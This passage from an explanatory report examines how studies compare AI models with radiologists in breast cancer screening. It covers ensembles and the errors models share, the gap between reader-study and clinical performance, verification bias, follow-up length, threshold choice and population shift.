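It seems unfair to compare the combined opinions of several radiologists with the output of a single model. Developers can combine models too, and doing so often helps. But models make some of the same errors as each other, just as people do, so researchers have to measure how much combining helps in each case.

In mammography, pooling models closed about 40% of the gap between the best model and a single radiologist for American women, and just over half of it for Swedish women. In *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms*, Schaffter, Buist and colleagues (2020) tested the ensemble from the 2016–2017 DREAM challenge on both groups. On the American mammograms, with sensitivity fixed at the radiologists' 85.9%, the best single model correctly cleared 66.3% of the healthy women, the ensemble 76.1%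 and the radiologists 90.5%.

Adding one radiologist's opinion to the ensemble helped more than pooling the models had. The combination cleared 92.0% of the healthy American women and 98.5% of the Swedish ones, beating the single radiologist in both countries. Adding the ensemble to the Swedish consensus did not improve it. *External Validation of an Ensemble Model for Automated Mammography Interpretation* later reported that the ensemble itself did worse in a more diverse American population.

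Recent language models also share errors, as these older mammography models do. Chen (2026) tested 67 language models in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* A vote can only pick an answer that at least one model gave, so it fails on any question that every model gets wrong. On one set of 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on 17, so a vote could score at most 94.8%. The best single model scored 83.6%.

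That leaves plenty of room for improvement in theory, but a vote can't identify which model is right. Chen also tried every trio from a group of 15 models. On the harder of two tests, the majority vote scored on average ten points below the trio's best member, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one.

Mixing models of similar quality worked better. In one test, three answers from different models beat three answers from the best model by 2.7 points on average. Errors correlated at 0.42 between the different models and at 0.80 between repeated answers from the same model. By the formula above, the three mixed answers are worth about 1.6 independent answers, and the three repeated ones about 1.2. The formula is only a guide, because Chen proves that with three or more models, the correlations between pairs do not determine how often all of them fail together.

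*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

Averaging numerical estimates has the same limit. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models to estimate unfamiliar quantities. Averaging repeated answers from one model reduced its random variation, but the models tended to be wrong about the same questions in the same direction. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 with less weight on the most extreme questions. The 15 models were therefore equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.5 independent ones, and averaging their estimates barely reduced the error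 they shared.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves more generally that when every pair of models has the same correlation, the error rate can stay above zero no matter how many models are added. The problem also occurs outside language models. In *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), averaging epidemic forecasting models cut the error by 34%, when independent and unbiased models would have cut it by 97%.

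Neither people nor models gain as much from a panel as its size suggests. Dooskin's 15 experts were worth about 1.8 independent experts, and panels of 16 votes from a language model on the same kind of task were worth about two independent votes or slightly more. A study that compares a panel of people with a single model should also report a panel of models, though the gain from the model panel won't necessarily cancel the gain from the human one.

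Combining experts with models may bring the largest gains, because people and models tend to fail on different cases. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, with more than 40,000 sets of diagnoses from physicians on 2,133 written medical cases. The five models combined beat 85% of the individual physicians, but mixed groups of physicians and models did better than groups of only physicians or only models.

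The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists of five in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. An individual physician named it in about a third of those cases. Adding even one physician to the five models therefore improved their diagnoses, although four of the five models were better than the average physician.

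## Do experts perform as well in a test as at work?

In the few studies that have compared the two directly, radiologists have mostly done worse in tests than at work. Any such drop inflates the model's advantage by the same amount, because the model gives an image the same score in either setting.

The large Danish and British studies avoided this problem because their human scores came from decisions about real patients. Many other comparisons rely on *reader studies*, experiments in which specialists read a prepared set of cases without treating the patients.

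### How a test differs from the clinic

The proportion of women with cancer is usually far higher in a reader study than in a screening clinic. At the Danish rate of 0.8%, a random sample would need about 12,500 women to include 100 with cancer. Few specialists would volunteer to read that many images, so researchers *enrich* the set with cancer cases, often until they make up a quarter or half of it.

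The readers usually know or guess that the set is enriched. They also know that no woman will be called back, or go untreated, because of their decisions. And many sets leave out the woman's medical history and her earlier mammograms, which radiologists use at work to judge whether a mark is new.

These conditions could change a reader's score in two ways. Readers who expect more cancer might flag more cases, which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, as lowering a model's threshold does. Missing information, fatigue or low stakes might make readers worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue, which can lower both sensitivity and specificity.

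### The same readers on the same images

In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) asked nine experienced radiologists to reread mammograms they had judged at work, mixed with others none of them had seen. The radiologists knew the set was enriched, but not by how much, and were told to rate the cases as if they were screening. On average they had done better in the clinic (p = 0.035), and their scores had been closer together there (p < 0.01). These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but the p-values don't measure how large they were.

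Boone, Halligan and colleagues (2011) also report in *Systematic review* that average sensitivity and average specificity were both higher in the clinic than in the test. The radiologists were therefore less accurate in the test, not just more willing to flag cases.

Boone and colleagues found only three studies that compared tests with everyday practice, including one on mammography and one on endoscopic ultrasound. All three found that readers performed better in practice. That contradicts a common belief that readers do better away from the pressures of the clinic. The reviewers suggest that readers may try less hard when their answers don't affect a patient's care, or may be tired, since they often read for studies outside normal hours. In the ultrasound study, the gap between test and practice narrowed when the doctors had the patients' clinical information.

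Memory probably doesn't distort such comparisons much. In another study in the review, eight radiologists reread mammograms they had first seen 14 to 36 months earlier. Seven recognised none of them, and the eighth recognised one but misread it.

In a more reassuring Australian study, *Screening Mammography*, Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) concluded that tests describe a group's clinical decisions reasonably well, provided the readers have earlier mammograms. They gave ten expert readers 200 of their own past cases each and measured how well the new decisions agreed with the old ones, using Kendall's W, which has a maximum of 1. Agreement was 0.72 when readers took the test in their own clinic, 0.73 in a laboratory, and 0.69 in a laboratory without earlier mammograms. Five other experts who read one set twice under identical conditions reached 0.77.

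With only two readings, though, a W of 0.5 means no correlation. As ordinary rank correlations, the three test results are 0.44, 0.46 and 0.38, compared with 0.54 for the repeated readings. The experts agreed only moderately with themselves even under identical conditions, and slightly less when they moved from work to a test.

The Australian readers also tended to find more cancers in the test than they had at work, although the differences were not statistically significant. The design of the sets alone could produce this. A complete set held ten cancers that the reader had found at work and ten they had missed, which fixed their clinical sensitivity on that set at 50%. A reader who normally finds more than half of such cancers should score above 50% on a second reading. The five other experts had a median sensitivity of 70% on one of these sets.

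Soh and colleagues offer another explanation for the earlier results, which is that the radiologists did worse in the test because they lacked aids they had in the clinic. In the study by Gur and colleagues, the missing aid was detection software, and in the other mammography study it was ultrasound and magnified images. If Soh and colleagues are right, the radiologists were no less skilled in the test, but their scores still understate what they achieve at work.

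Where radiologists take a test seems to make little difference. Soh and colleagues found almost the same agreement in the clinic and the laboratory. Across 562 readings, *Radiologist Self-training* found no significant difference between Australian radiologists who took standard test sets at workshops and those who took them at their workplaces.

### Readers flag far more people in tests

In *Radiologists’ Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, Mohd Norsuddin, Mello-Thoms and colleagues (2019) gave five experienced radiologists 200 cases, 20 of them with cancer, and let them recall as many as they liked. The radiologists recalled between 18.5% and 34% of the cases. The Australian screening programme aims to recall about 10% of women at their first visit and 5% afterwards.

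Months later the same radiologists read the same images again, but were allowed to recall only 10% of the patients for further tests. Their median sensitivity fell from 80% to 55%, and their median specificity rose from 81% to 95%. A model with 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity would find fewer cancers than the median radiologist did in the first reading, but more than in the second. According to *Imaging Technology and Practice Assessments*, an editorial from the group that reported the laboratory effect, even a limit like this may not reproduce how radiologists behave in the clinic.

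Some of the extra recalls may occur because readers expect disease. In one experiment reviewed by Boone and colleagues, six readers looked for blood clots in lung scans. They found 60% of the clots when a fifth of the scans had one, and 75% when three fifths did. In two analyses of chest X-rays, the area under the ROC curve did not change significantly as the share of abnormal cases varied from 2% to 28%. The results are compatible, because a reader who flags more cases moves along the same ROC curve and leaves the area unchanged.

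The lack of previous mammograms probably matters too. *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection* notes that in most earlier studies, access to a woman's previous images reduced false alarms without changing the number of cancers found. That fits the British first readers' much higher recall rate at first visits.

In a much larger British test, readers also flagged many healthy cases. Readers in the NHS screening programme regularly take a quality test called PERFORMS, with 60 difficult cases in each set. Researchers at the University of Nottingham ran Lunit's commercial software on two of the sets and compared it with 552 readers, who made up 68% of the programme's workforce. The readers averaged 90% sensitivity and 76% specificity, and the software scored 91% and 77%, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Performs Comparably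 to Human Readers of Mammograms* (2023).

The researchers lowered the software's threshold from the developer's recommended 10.38 to about 3 so that it matched the average reader on one measure, leaving only the other to compare. The low threshold also shows that the readers flagged cases freely. The average human score is very precise because it comes from 552 readers, but the software's sensitivity was measured on 70 breasts with cancer, so its margin of error is about seven points either way.

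Researchers sometimes try to correct for enrichment by giving the healthy cases more weight. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) tested radiologists on cases from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer, and then reweighted the results to match a cancer rate of 0.6%. With two human readers, the estimated recall rate was still 16.8%, about four times the 4.0% in the British services. Reweighting corrects the proportion of cancers, but not any effect the enriched test had on the readers' decisions.

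| Human readers | Setting | Healthy cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RSNA, 552 British readers | Test | 24% |
| Mohd Norsuddin and colleagues, no limit on recalls | Test | 19% |
| Sossavi and colleagues, first readers | Test | 16% |
| Typical American screening | Work | about 11% |
| Kelly and colleagues, first readers | Work | 4.8% |
| Elhakim and colleagues, first readers | Work | 2.2% |

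Harder cases explain part of the difference. But the Australian radiologists wrongly flagged only 5% of the healthy women once they had a limit, so much of the difference comes from how readily readers flag a case. This also affects how the model is tested. If researchers match a model to readers who flag a quarter of the healthy cases, they measure its performance at a threshold that no screening service would use.

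### What difficult cases do to each side

The paper behind Google's 2020 claim, *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*, also included a reader study. Six American radiologists read 500 cases: 125 women with cancer, 125 whose biopsies had found no cancer, and 250 who had never had a biopsy. The analysis used 465 of these cases. The system outscored all six radiologists, with an area under the curve of 0.740 compared with their average of 0.625, a difference of 0.115 (95% confidence interval 0.055 to 0.175).

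An area of 0.625 is low for qualified specialists, since guessing would score 0.5. About half of the cancers were found more than a year after the mammogram, so some may not have been visible on it. All the radiologists were qualified to read screening mammograms, but not all had specialist training in breast imaging. The paper acknowledges that more specialised readers might have set a higher baseline. Missing information is a less likely cause, because the radiologists had earlier mammograms and patient histories where these existed, while the system was given only the current images.

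The mix of cases in the reader study lowered both the experts' and the system's scores. Adding more randomly chosen women with cancer would not change a model's expected sensitivity, specificity or area under the curve, but changing which healthy women are included does affect its scores. Women with a negative biopsy made up a third of the healthy women in the reader study, compared with about 1.4% in ordinary screening at that hospital, according to the paper's sampling weights. The system's area under the curve was 0.811 on the full American sample, weighted to resemble ordinary screening, and lower in the reader study.

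However, the model's and the radiologists' performance need not drop equally. Women usually have a biopsy because a radiologist has seen something worrying, so a set with many negative biopsies contains many cases that have already misled a radiologist, but not necessarily the model.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. The overall area under the curve is an average of the areas for each type of healthy woman, weighted by how common that type is. Suppose radiologists and a model both score 0.85 when the healthy women have never had a biopsy, but the radiologists score 0.55 and the model 0.70 when the healthy women have had negative biopsies.

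| Share of healthy women with a negative biopsy | Radiologists | Model | Model's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% (ordinary screening) | 0.846 | 0.848 | 0.002 |
| 33% (enriched set) | 0.750 | 0.800 | 0.050 |

The model goes from a virtual tie to a clear lead, although nobody's skill has changed.

Enrichment probably doesn't explain all of Google's result, because the system also beat the hospital's original readers on the weighted sample. How much enrichment contributed is unknown, because the six radiologists have no comparable score on an ordinary mix of women.

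### Why small and large studies disagreed

In the five reader studies that Freeman and colleagues reviewed in 2021, which included 1,086 women in total, AI outperformed the radiologists every time. In much larger comparisons with decisions made at work, most systems did worse than a single radiologist. The reviewers warned that the human scores in the reader studies do not represent clinical practice, and cited the laboratory effect.

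The laboratory effect may well have contributed, but the five wins are weaker evidence than they look. Three of them compared the same radiologists with and without AI help. In one of those three, radiologists had originally missed all of the cancers, which left plenty of room for the software to help.

Only two of the five studies tested AI on its own. In one, an in-house system from the company DeepHealth found 14.2 percentage points more of the cancers than five American radiologists did at the same specificity. That specificity was 66.9%, far below what is normal in screening.

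In the other, an early version of Transpara beat nine Dutch radiologists by three points, with a confidence interval from −6.2 to +12.6. A later version trailed the Danish first readers by 5.1 points. That deficit lies inside the interval, so the small study and the large one do not clearly disagree.

Most of the losses in the large studies also came from one source, the DREAM challenge. Of the four systems unconnected to it, two beat a single radiologist and two did worse.

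Publication bias could explain part of the contrast, because a company that tests its own product can withhold a poor result, while a competition ranks every entrant. But it cannot explain all of it, because even the best entrant in the competition did worse than the first reader. The large studies were also biased in the radiologists' favour, since the original readers had decided which women got further tests.

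AI does not always outperform radiologists in reader studies. Sossavi and colleagues set the threshold of a commercial system, Breast-SlimView, to match the average sensitivity of five radiologists. The software then correctly cleared 71.5% of the healthy cases, compared with 84.5% for the radiologists. At least one author is affiliated with the manufacturer, Hera-MI, so the company helped to publish a result unfavourable to its own product.

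## How do the reference standard and the threshold change the result?

Either the reference standard or the threshold can change whether the model outperforms the experts. Google's system found 91% of the cancers that British services had diagnosed straight after screening, while the services had, by definition, found all of them. The system did better than the services only when cancers diagnosed up to 39 months later were also counted. A small change in the threshold can add thousands of recalls.

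### Only women whom people recalled had biopsies

A biopsy can show whether a suspicious mark is cancer, but in an archive of old mammograms, usually only women recalled by human readers had a biopsy. A tumour that only the AI system flags therefore counts as a false alarm unless it is diagnosed before the follow-up ends. Statisticians call this distortion *verification bias*.

Suppose 100 women have tumours. The readers flag 70 of them and the system also flags 70, with 50 women flagged by both, so the two are equally good at finding tumours. Of the 30 tumours that the readers missed, half surface within a year or two and the rest take longer.

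| Cancers that count | Readers find | System finds | System's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 diagnosed after the readers' recalls | 70 (100%) | 50 (71%) | −29 points |
| 85, after a short follow-up | 70 (82%) | 60 (71%) | −12 points |
| All 100 | 70 (70%) | 70 (70%) | 0 |

The first row includes only *screen-detected* cancers, which doctors diagnose in the tests that follow a recall. The readers' consensus decision always scores 100% on these cancers because any cancer they didn't flag is left out.

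A second group of people would not find 100% of the screen-detected cancers. Warren and colleagues had specialists repeat the arbitration for two London services, starting from the same first and second opinions, and the human team recalled 92.6% of those cancers. Google's system, reading alone, flagged 94.3%.

The problem also arises outside medicine. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes it for any task in which a human decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail, for instance, never learns whether that person would have returned for trial. Researchers want P(*Y* = 1 | *X*), the chance of the outcome given the recorded information, but the data give them P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *D* = 1), the chance among cases where the human decision *D* led to a check. The problem is milder in screening than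 in bail, because follow-up eventually reveals some of the missing outcomes.

Statistical corrections need strong assumptions. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), the problem is worse when the decision maker sees more than the algorithm, and the data may then give only a range of possible answers. To get a single answer, the paper assumes that among cases with the same recorded information, whether a case is checked is unrelated to its outcome, and that every kind of case has some chance of being checked. Neither assumption fits mammography well, because readers consult earlier mammograms that Google's system never uses, and women with plainly normal images almost never have a biopsy.

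A better remedy is to run the system as women come in for screening and follow up anyone flagged by either the system or the radiologists, as the Stockholm study did. Freeman and colleagues expect little bias from that design. Restricting a study to women who had biopsies makes the diagnoses more certain but distorts the mix of cases. *Clinical Performance Tradeoffs of ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking (OpenAI) Compared with Radiologist Interpretation* used 100 such examinations and warns that the resulting specificity does not represent ordinary screening.

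But many of the flags that only a model raises are false alarms. Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, reviewed 120 Norwegian mammograms that two AI systems had both ranked among the riskiest 5%, although the women had no cancer diagnosis in up to six years of follow-up. In about 70% of them, the systems had marked only calcifications, small calcium deposits that are often harmless. Two radiologists judged 56 of 60 cases normal when they could see earlier mammograms, and 35 of 60 when they could not. The radiologists knew that no cancer had followed, which must have made the marks easier to dismiss.

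### The Danish readers and the AI found different cancers

Elhakim and colleagues counted both screen-detected cancers and *interval cancers*, which are found between screenings. Because the threshold was set to match the first reader's sensitivity, the totals for the system and the reader are equal, but the mix of the two kinds is very different.

| | Screen-detected (1,479) | Interval (562) | All (2,041) |
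|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | 1,262 (85.3%) | 39 (6.9%) | 1,301 |
| Transpara | 1,162 (78.6%) | 139 (24.7%) | 1,301 |
| Consensus | 1,479 (100%) | 30 (5.3%) | 1,509 |

The first reader caught 100 more of the screen-detected cancers than the AI did, but 100 fewer of the interval cancers. A study that stopped at the screening visit would show the radiologist clearly ahead, and one that looked only at interval cancers would show the AI far ahead.

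Neither column is a fair test on its own, because the first contains only cancers that people caught and the second contains almost only cancers that they missed. The consensus is therefore bound to do badly in the second column, where its 30 successes are women whom the service recalled but who were not diagnosed until later.

The pattern appears with Lunit's software as well as Transpara. Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues (2023), in *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, ran Lunit's software on nearly the same Danish examinations. At matched sensitivity, the software found 1,166 screen-detected cancers and 126 interval cancers, while the first reader found 1,252 and 39.

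Chance explains only a little of the AI's success with interval cancers. Transpara wrongly flagged about 3.5% of the healthy women. Flagging at random at that rate would have picked out about 20 of the 562 interval cancers, but Transpara picked out 139. Some of those flags may still have marked the wrong spot. Elhakim and colleagues cite an earlier study of Transpara on interval cancers that radiologists had missed or that had shown only faint signs. Among the cases the software flagged, its mark was in the right place only 58% of the time.

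Elhakim and colleagues also tried a longer follow-up, adding cancers found at the next screening and those diagnosed up to seven years later. Transpara then had higher sensitivity than the first reader at both thresholds, including the one where it had been 5.1 points lower.

### How 39 months of follow-up gave Google's system its lead

Sensitivity also depends on the reference standard in the British data. Kelly and colleagues report a sensitivity of 54.1% for Google's system when cancers found during 39 months of follow-up are included, and 91.3% when only screen-detected cancers count. Specificity hardly changes (94.3% and 94.1%), because a few hundred later cancers make little difference among more than 110,000 healthy women.

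The published rates also show that the system's lead over the consensus came from cancers that doctors diagnosed later. The services must have recalled all 876 women with screen-detected cancers, and their overall detection rate implies that they recalled about 55 of the women diagnosed later.

| | Screen-detected (876) | Diagnosed later (1,125) | All (2,001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's system | about 800 | about 282 | 1,082 |
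| Consensus | 876 | about 55 | about 931 |

The system identified about 76 fewer cancers in the first group and 227 more in the second, for an overall lead of 151. Of the 282 later cancers it identified, 84 were interval cancers and 198 were found at the next screening, three years later.

If follow-up had ended just before that next screening, as it did in the main Danish analysis, the system would have found 884 cancers. The consensus would have found between 876 and 931, depending on how many of its 55 were interval cancers. The system would therefore have been anywhere from eight cancers ahead to 47 behind. Even a deficit of 47 is only about four percentage points, compared with 15 in Denmark, so the longer follow-up can explain why the result reversed, but not the whole difference between the two studies.

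The location of the flags also matters here. When the system correctly flagged a woman who was diagnosed later, it marked the tumour itself in 58% of interval cancers and 53% of next-round cancers. If only those counted, its count of later cancers would fall from 282 to about 154, and its lead over the consensus would fall to about 23. This test is stricter on the system than on the services, since nobody checked whether the services had recalled their 55 women for the right spot.

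### Early detection or overdiagnosis?

Whether the later cancers should count in the score depends on how much an earlier recall would have helped. The case for counting them is strongest for interval cancers, which have a worse outlook on average than screen-detected ones. Freeman and colleagues also point out that interval cancers cannot be harmless cancers found by screening, since screening did not find them.

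But a flag from the model does not mean that the cancer would have been diagnosed at screening. Elhakim and colleagues caution that most interval cancers were either invisible at screening or had not yet developed, so further tests would probably have found nothing. Human recalls do not always lead to a prompt diagnosis either, since the services recalled roughly 55 British women and 30 Danish women whose cancers were diagnosed only later.

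Next-round cancers are harder to judge, because many of them cause no symptoms when doctors find them. Some would be *overdiagnosed*, meaning that they would never have caused symptoms in the woman's lifetime. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* that published estimates of overdiagnosis range from about 10% to more than 50%. Finding an overdiagnosed cancer three years sooner does not help the woman and makes her a patient for three more years. Freeman and colleagues report that autopsy studies suggest about 4% of women die with breast cancer but not because of it, so a more sensitive system could find many harmless cancers. An archive cannot show how many it would find, because a harmless cancer that nobody biopsied looks the same in the records as a false alarm.

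Somewhat reassuringly, Kelly and colleagues found that their system's lead over the first readers was larger for higher-risk cancers (55% against 44%) than for lower-risk ones (53% against 47%), where the difference could be due to chance. However, their higher-risk group is broad, as it includes every invasive cancer.

The best evidence comes from the Swedish randomised trial MASAI, although it tested radiologists with AI support, not AI alone. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report on 105,934 women. Half had standard double reading. For the other half, AI marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists read the images. Doctors followed up recalled women in both groups, so they could confirm any extra cancers straight away.

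Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. But overdiagnosis can raise sensitivity without helping anyone. If a programme finds seven cancers and misses three, its sensitivity is 70%. If it also finds three cancers that would never have caused harm, its sensitivity rises to 77% (10 out of 13).

The rate of interval cancers is a better guide, since it should fall if the extra detections are cancers that would soon have caused symptoms. It was 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The result is compatible with a useful gain in early detection and also with none.

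Services also have to act on an early sign for it to help. In the London experiment by Warren and colleagues, the team with AI initially flagged 32% of interval cancers and 34% of next-round cancers, compared with 15% and 13% for the human team. After arbitration, these figures fell to 9% and 8% with AI, and to 6% and just over 5% without it.

### Matching the threshold to the people

To match a model to a reader's sensitivity, researchers lower the score at which the model flags a woman until it has flagged as many cancers as the reader did, then compare false alarms. To match specificity, they lower the threshold until the model has raised as many false alarms as the reader, then compare the cancers found.

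The Danish study tested the model at two thresholds. The model produced 48% more recalls at the lower threshold (9.57) and detected 104 fewer cancers at the higher one (9.71). These results are two points on the same ROC curve and describe the same shortfall.

The thresholds are only 0.14 apart on a ten-point scale, but moving from the higher to the lower one adds about 3,460 recalls. That is 33 recalls for each of the 104 extra cancers, compared with about six per cancer at the higher threshold. Lowering a threshold further usually adds more recalls per extra cancer, since the clearest cancers already have the highest scores. Matching sensitivity can therefore require a very large number of extra recalls to make up a modest shortfall in cancers detected.

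The size of the effect depends on the software. When Kühl and colleagues matched Lunit's system to the first reader's sensitivity in the same region, the recall rate rose only from 2.8% to 3.0%.

The reference standard also affects the threshold at which the system matches the first reader. At a threshold of 9.57, Transpara found only 78.6% of the screen-detected cancers. If Elhakim and colleagues had counted only screen-detected cancers, they would have needed a lower threshold to reach the first reader's 85.3%, and the system would have recalled even more women. With the long follow-up, the system would have matched the first reader at a higher threshold and recalled fewer women.

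Elhakim and colleagues also chose their thresholds using the same women they tested the system on. Because the data included 2,041 cancers, this probably inflated the system's measured performance very little, but a service installing the software could not have known those thresholds in advance. Kelly and colleagues set theirs using earlier data from other women, which is closer to what a service would have to do. A threshold chosen that way can still become outdated after deployment.

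### What a five-point margin allows

The five-point margin that Kelly and colleagues set would have let Google's system raise twice as many false alarms as the first readers. The margin is even looser when the model is compared with people who rarely raise false alarms.

| Human baseline | False alarms per 1,000 healthy women | With specificity five points lower | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly and colleagues, first readers | 48 | 98 | 2.0 times |
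| Kelly and colleagues, consensus | 33 | 83 | 2.5 times |
| Elhakim and colleagues, first readers | 22 | 72 | 3.3 times |

Using a five-point margin for both measures also implies a judgement about how serious a missed cancer is relative to a false alarm. Among 1,000 British women, a five-point drop in sensitivity would mean 0.86 more missed cancers, and a five-point drop in specificity would mean 49 more false alarms. Equal margins therefore count one missed cancer as being as serious as 57 false alarms, because there were 57 healthy women for every woman with cancer. Warren and colleagues, who used the same margins, suggest that future studies consider a separate margin for specificity and note that their own could have been smaller.

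A margin can also be relative. The MASAI trial allowed up to 20% more interval cancers and passed narrowly, because the upper end of the confidence interval was an 18% increase. If the British study had applied a 20% limit to false alarms, Google's system would have been close to that limit when compared with the first readers, with a little under 20% more false alarms. It would have clearly failed when compared with the consensus, with about 75% more.

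### How many false alarms is one cancer worth?

Margins cover missed cancers and false alarms separately, but a screening programme has to weigh one against the other. A simple first step is to divide the extra recalls by the extra cancers detected. Per 1,000 British women, Google's system recalled 65 and detected 9.33 cancers, while the consensus recalled 40 and detected 8.03. The system therefore made (65 − 40) / (9.33 − 8.03), or about 19, extra recalls for each extra cancer detected. Compared with the first readers, it made about 6. Both figures include the recall of the woman with cancer, so the number of false alarms per extra cancer is one lower.

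Both figures depend on the long follow-up. If only screen-detected cancers counted, the system would have recalled more women and found fewer cancers than the consensus, so there would be no extra cancers to divide by.

Services that use AI as a safety net have needed fewer extra recalls to find each extra cancer. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, adding an AI-assisted review to double reading led to 70 more recalls and 24 more cancers detected, or about three recalls per cancer. The figure was five in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, where 55 extra recalls found 11 cancers. A stricter threshold would have found ten of those cancers with 45 recalls, so finding the eleventh took ten more recalls.

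Human readers made many of the decisions behind those results. In the second study, the AI flagged 1,345 women for another look, and readers recalled only 55 of them. In Germany, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists using AI found one more cancer per 1,000 women, with slightly fewer recalls (37.4 per 1,000 instead of 38.3).

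Whether 19 recalls is too many depends on how harmful a false alarm is. Wang and colleagues cite an American analysis of more than 3.5 million screenings in which 77% of women returned for screening after a correct all-clear, compared with 61% after a false alarm that led to short-interval follow-up and 67% after one that led to a biopsy recommendation. Some false alarms may therefore delay the diagnosis of later cancers. Wang and colleagues also put the annual cost of false-positive mammograms in the United States at $2.8 billion.

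*Net benefit* puts both errors on one scale. A programme first decides how many false alarms, *k*, it would accept to find one more cancer. Then

net benefit = cancers found − false alarms / *k*.

Choosing *k* is the same as choosing how likely cancer must be before a recall is worthwhile. If 20 false alarms are a fair price for one cancer, the programme should recall any woman whose chance of having cancer is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. Using the British figures, the net benefit per 1,000 women is:

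| False alarms accepted per cancer (*k*) | Google's system | First reader | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| 20 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 6.4 |
| 50 | 8.2 | 6.6 | 7.4 |

The system beats the first reader in every row. It beats the consensus only if a programme would accept more than about 18 false alarms per cancer, so at *k* = 10 the consensus beats the system.

This calculation values every cancer equally, including those that surfaced three years later. If flagging a later cancer is worth half as much as flagging a screen-detected one, the system's lead over the consensus drops from 151 cancers to the equivalent of about 38, with about 73 false alarms for each. If it is worth less than about a third as much, the system has no lead over the consensus at any value of *k*.

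## What happens to the advantage when the patients or the equipment change?

The advantage can grow, vanish or change sign, because new patients or new equipment rarely affect the model and the human readers equally. A *population shift* is any difference between the cases on which researchers measured a result and the cases to which someone applies it. Its effect on the advantage is

new advantage = old advantage + change in the model's score − change in the human score.

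If the model and the experts both lose five points on the new cases, the advantage stays the same. If the model's score doesn't change while the experts improve, the advantage shrinks. Calculating the change in the advantage therefore requires testing both the model and the experts on the new cases.

### Four kinds of shift

| What changes | Model's score at a fixed threshold | Human score |
|---|---|---|
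| How common the disease is | Sensitivity and specificity stay the same | Can move, because people flag more cases when they expect more disease |
| How obvious the cases are | Moves | Moves, often by a different amount |
| The equipment | Moves, sometimes a lot | Can move too |
| Reading practice | Stays the same | Moves |

If the disease becomes rarer and nothing else changes, the model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but it raises more false alarms for each extra case it finds. In the archive study by Kelly and colleagues, Google's system raised about 18 false alarms for each cancer it found beyond the consensus. If cancer were half as common, it would raise about 37 with the same sensitivities and specificities.

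A change in reading practice does the opposite, changing the human score but not the model's. Typical American readers wrongly flag about 11% of healthy women, and the Danish first readers wrongly flagged 2.2%. A model that wrongly flagged 6% in both countries would have a five-point lead in specificity in the United States and a deficit of almost four points in Denmark.

### Women with symptoms

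Women who go to a clinic with a lump or pain are more likely to have cancer than women who attend screening, and their tumours are generally larger. In *Performance of a Screening Mammography AI Algorithm Repurposed for Symptomatic Mammography*, Ngo, Niller and colleagues (2026) ran Lunit's screening software on the mammograms of 78 such women at a hospital in Freiburg, Germany. Two breast specialists agreed on a reading of the same images without seeing the clinical records.

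Fifteen of the women's breasts had cancer and 141 did not. The software found 14 of the cancers and the specialists found 13. Both found all ten cancers in women with a lump that doctors could feel, so neither had an advantage in that group.

The large difference was in false alarms. The software flagged 30 of the healthy breasts and the specialists flagged one, so the software's specificity was about 21 points lower. Twenty-six of its false alarms were in dense breasts, where the specialists raised none. Benign lumps and cysts are also more common in a clinic for patients with symptoms than at screening, so software has more harmless marks to flag there.

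The software's area under the curve was 0.96, which on its own would suggest that it worked well on the new patients. Because it ranked cases so well, a higher threshold might have removed many of the false alarms while missing few additional cancers. But the study is small, and the team excluded 1,517 of the 2,118 women it considered because they lacked a biopsy or adequate follow-up.

### First screens

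In the British results, the readers' behaviour changed much more than the model's between first and later screens. Kelly and colleagues published recall rates for first screens and for all screens, from which the rates for later screens can be calculated.

| | First screens (16,104 women) | Later screens (99,869 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Google's system | 7.1% | about 6.4% |
| First reader | 11.8% | about 4.5% |
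| Consensus | 8.5% | about 3.3% |

The first readers' recall rate was 2.6 times as high at first screens as at later ones, while the system's was only 1.1 times as high. The system's rate was therefore 4.7 percentage points lower than the first readers' at first screens, but about 1.9 points higher at later ones. The national programme's targets allow for more recalls at first screens, with a referral rate 2.3 times as high as at later ones. The lack of earlier images may not be the only cause of the difference between first and later screens, because first-time attenders in Britain are also mostly in their early fifties.

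First screens made up 14% of the British sample. At these rates, the system and the first readers would recall the same number of women in a service where first screens made up about 29%. Above that share, the system would recall fewer.

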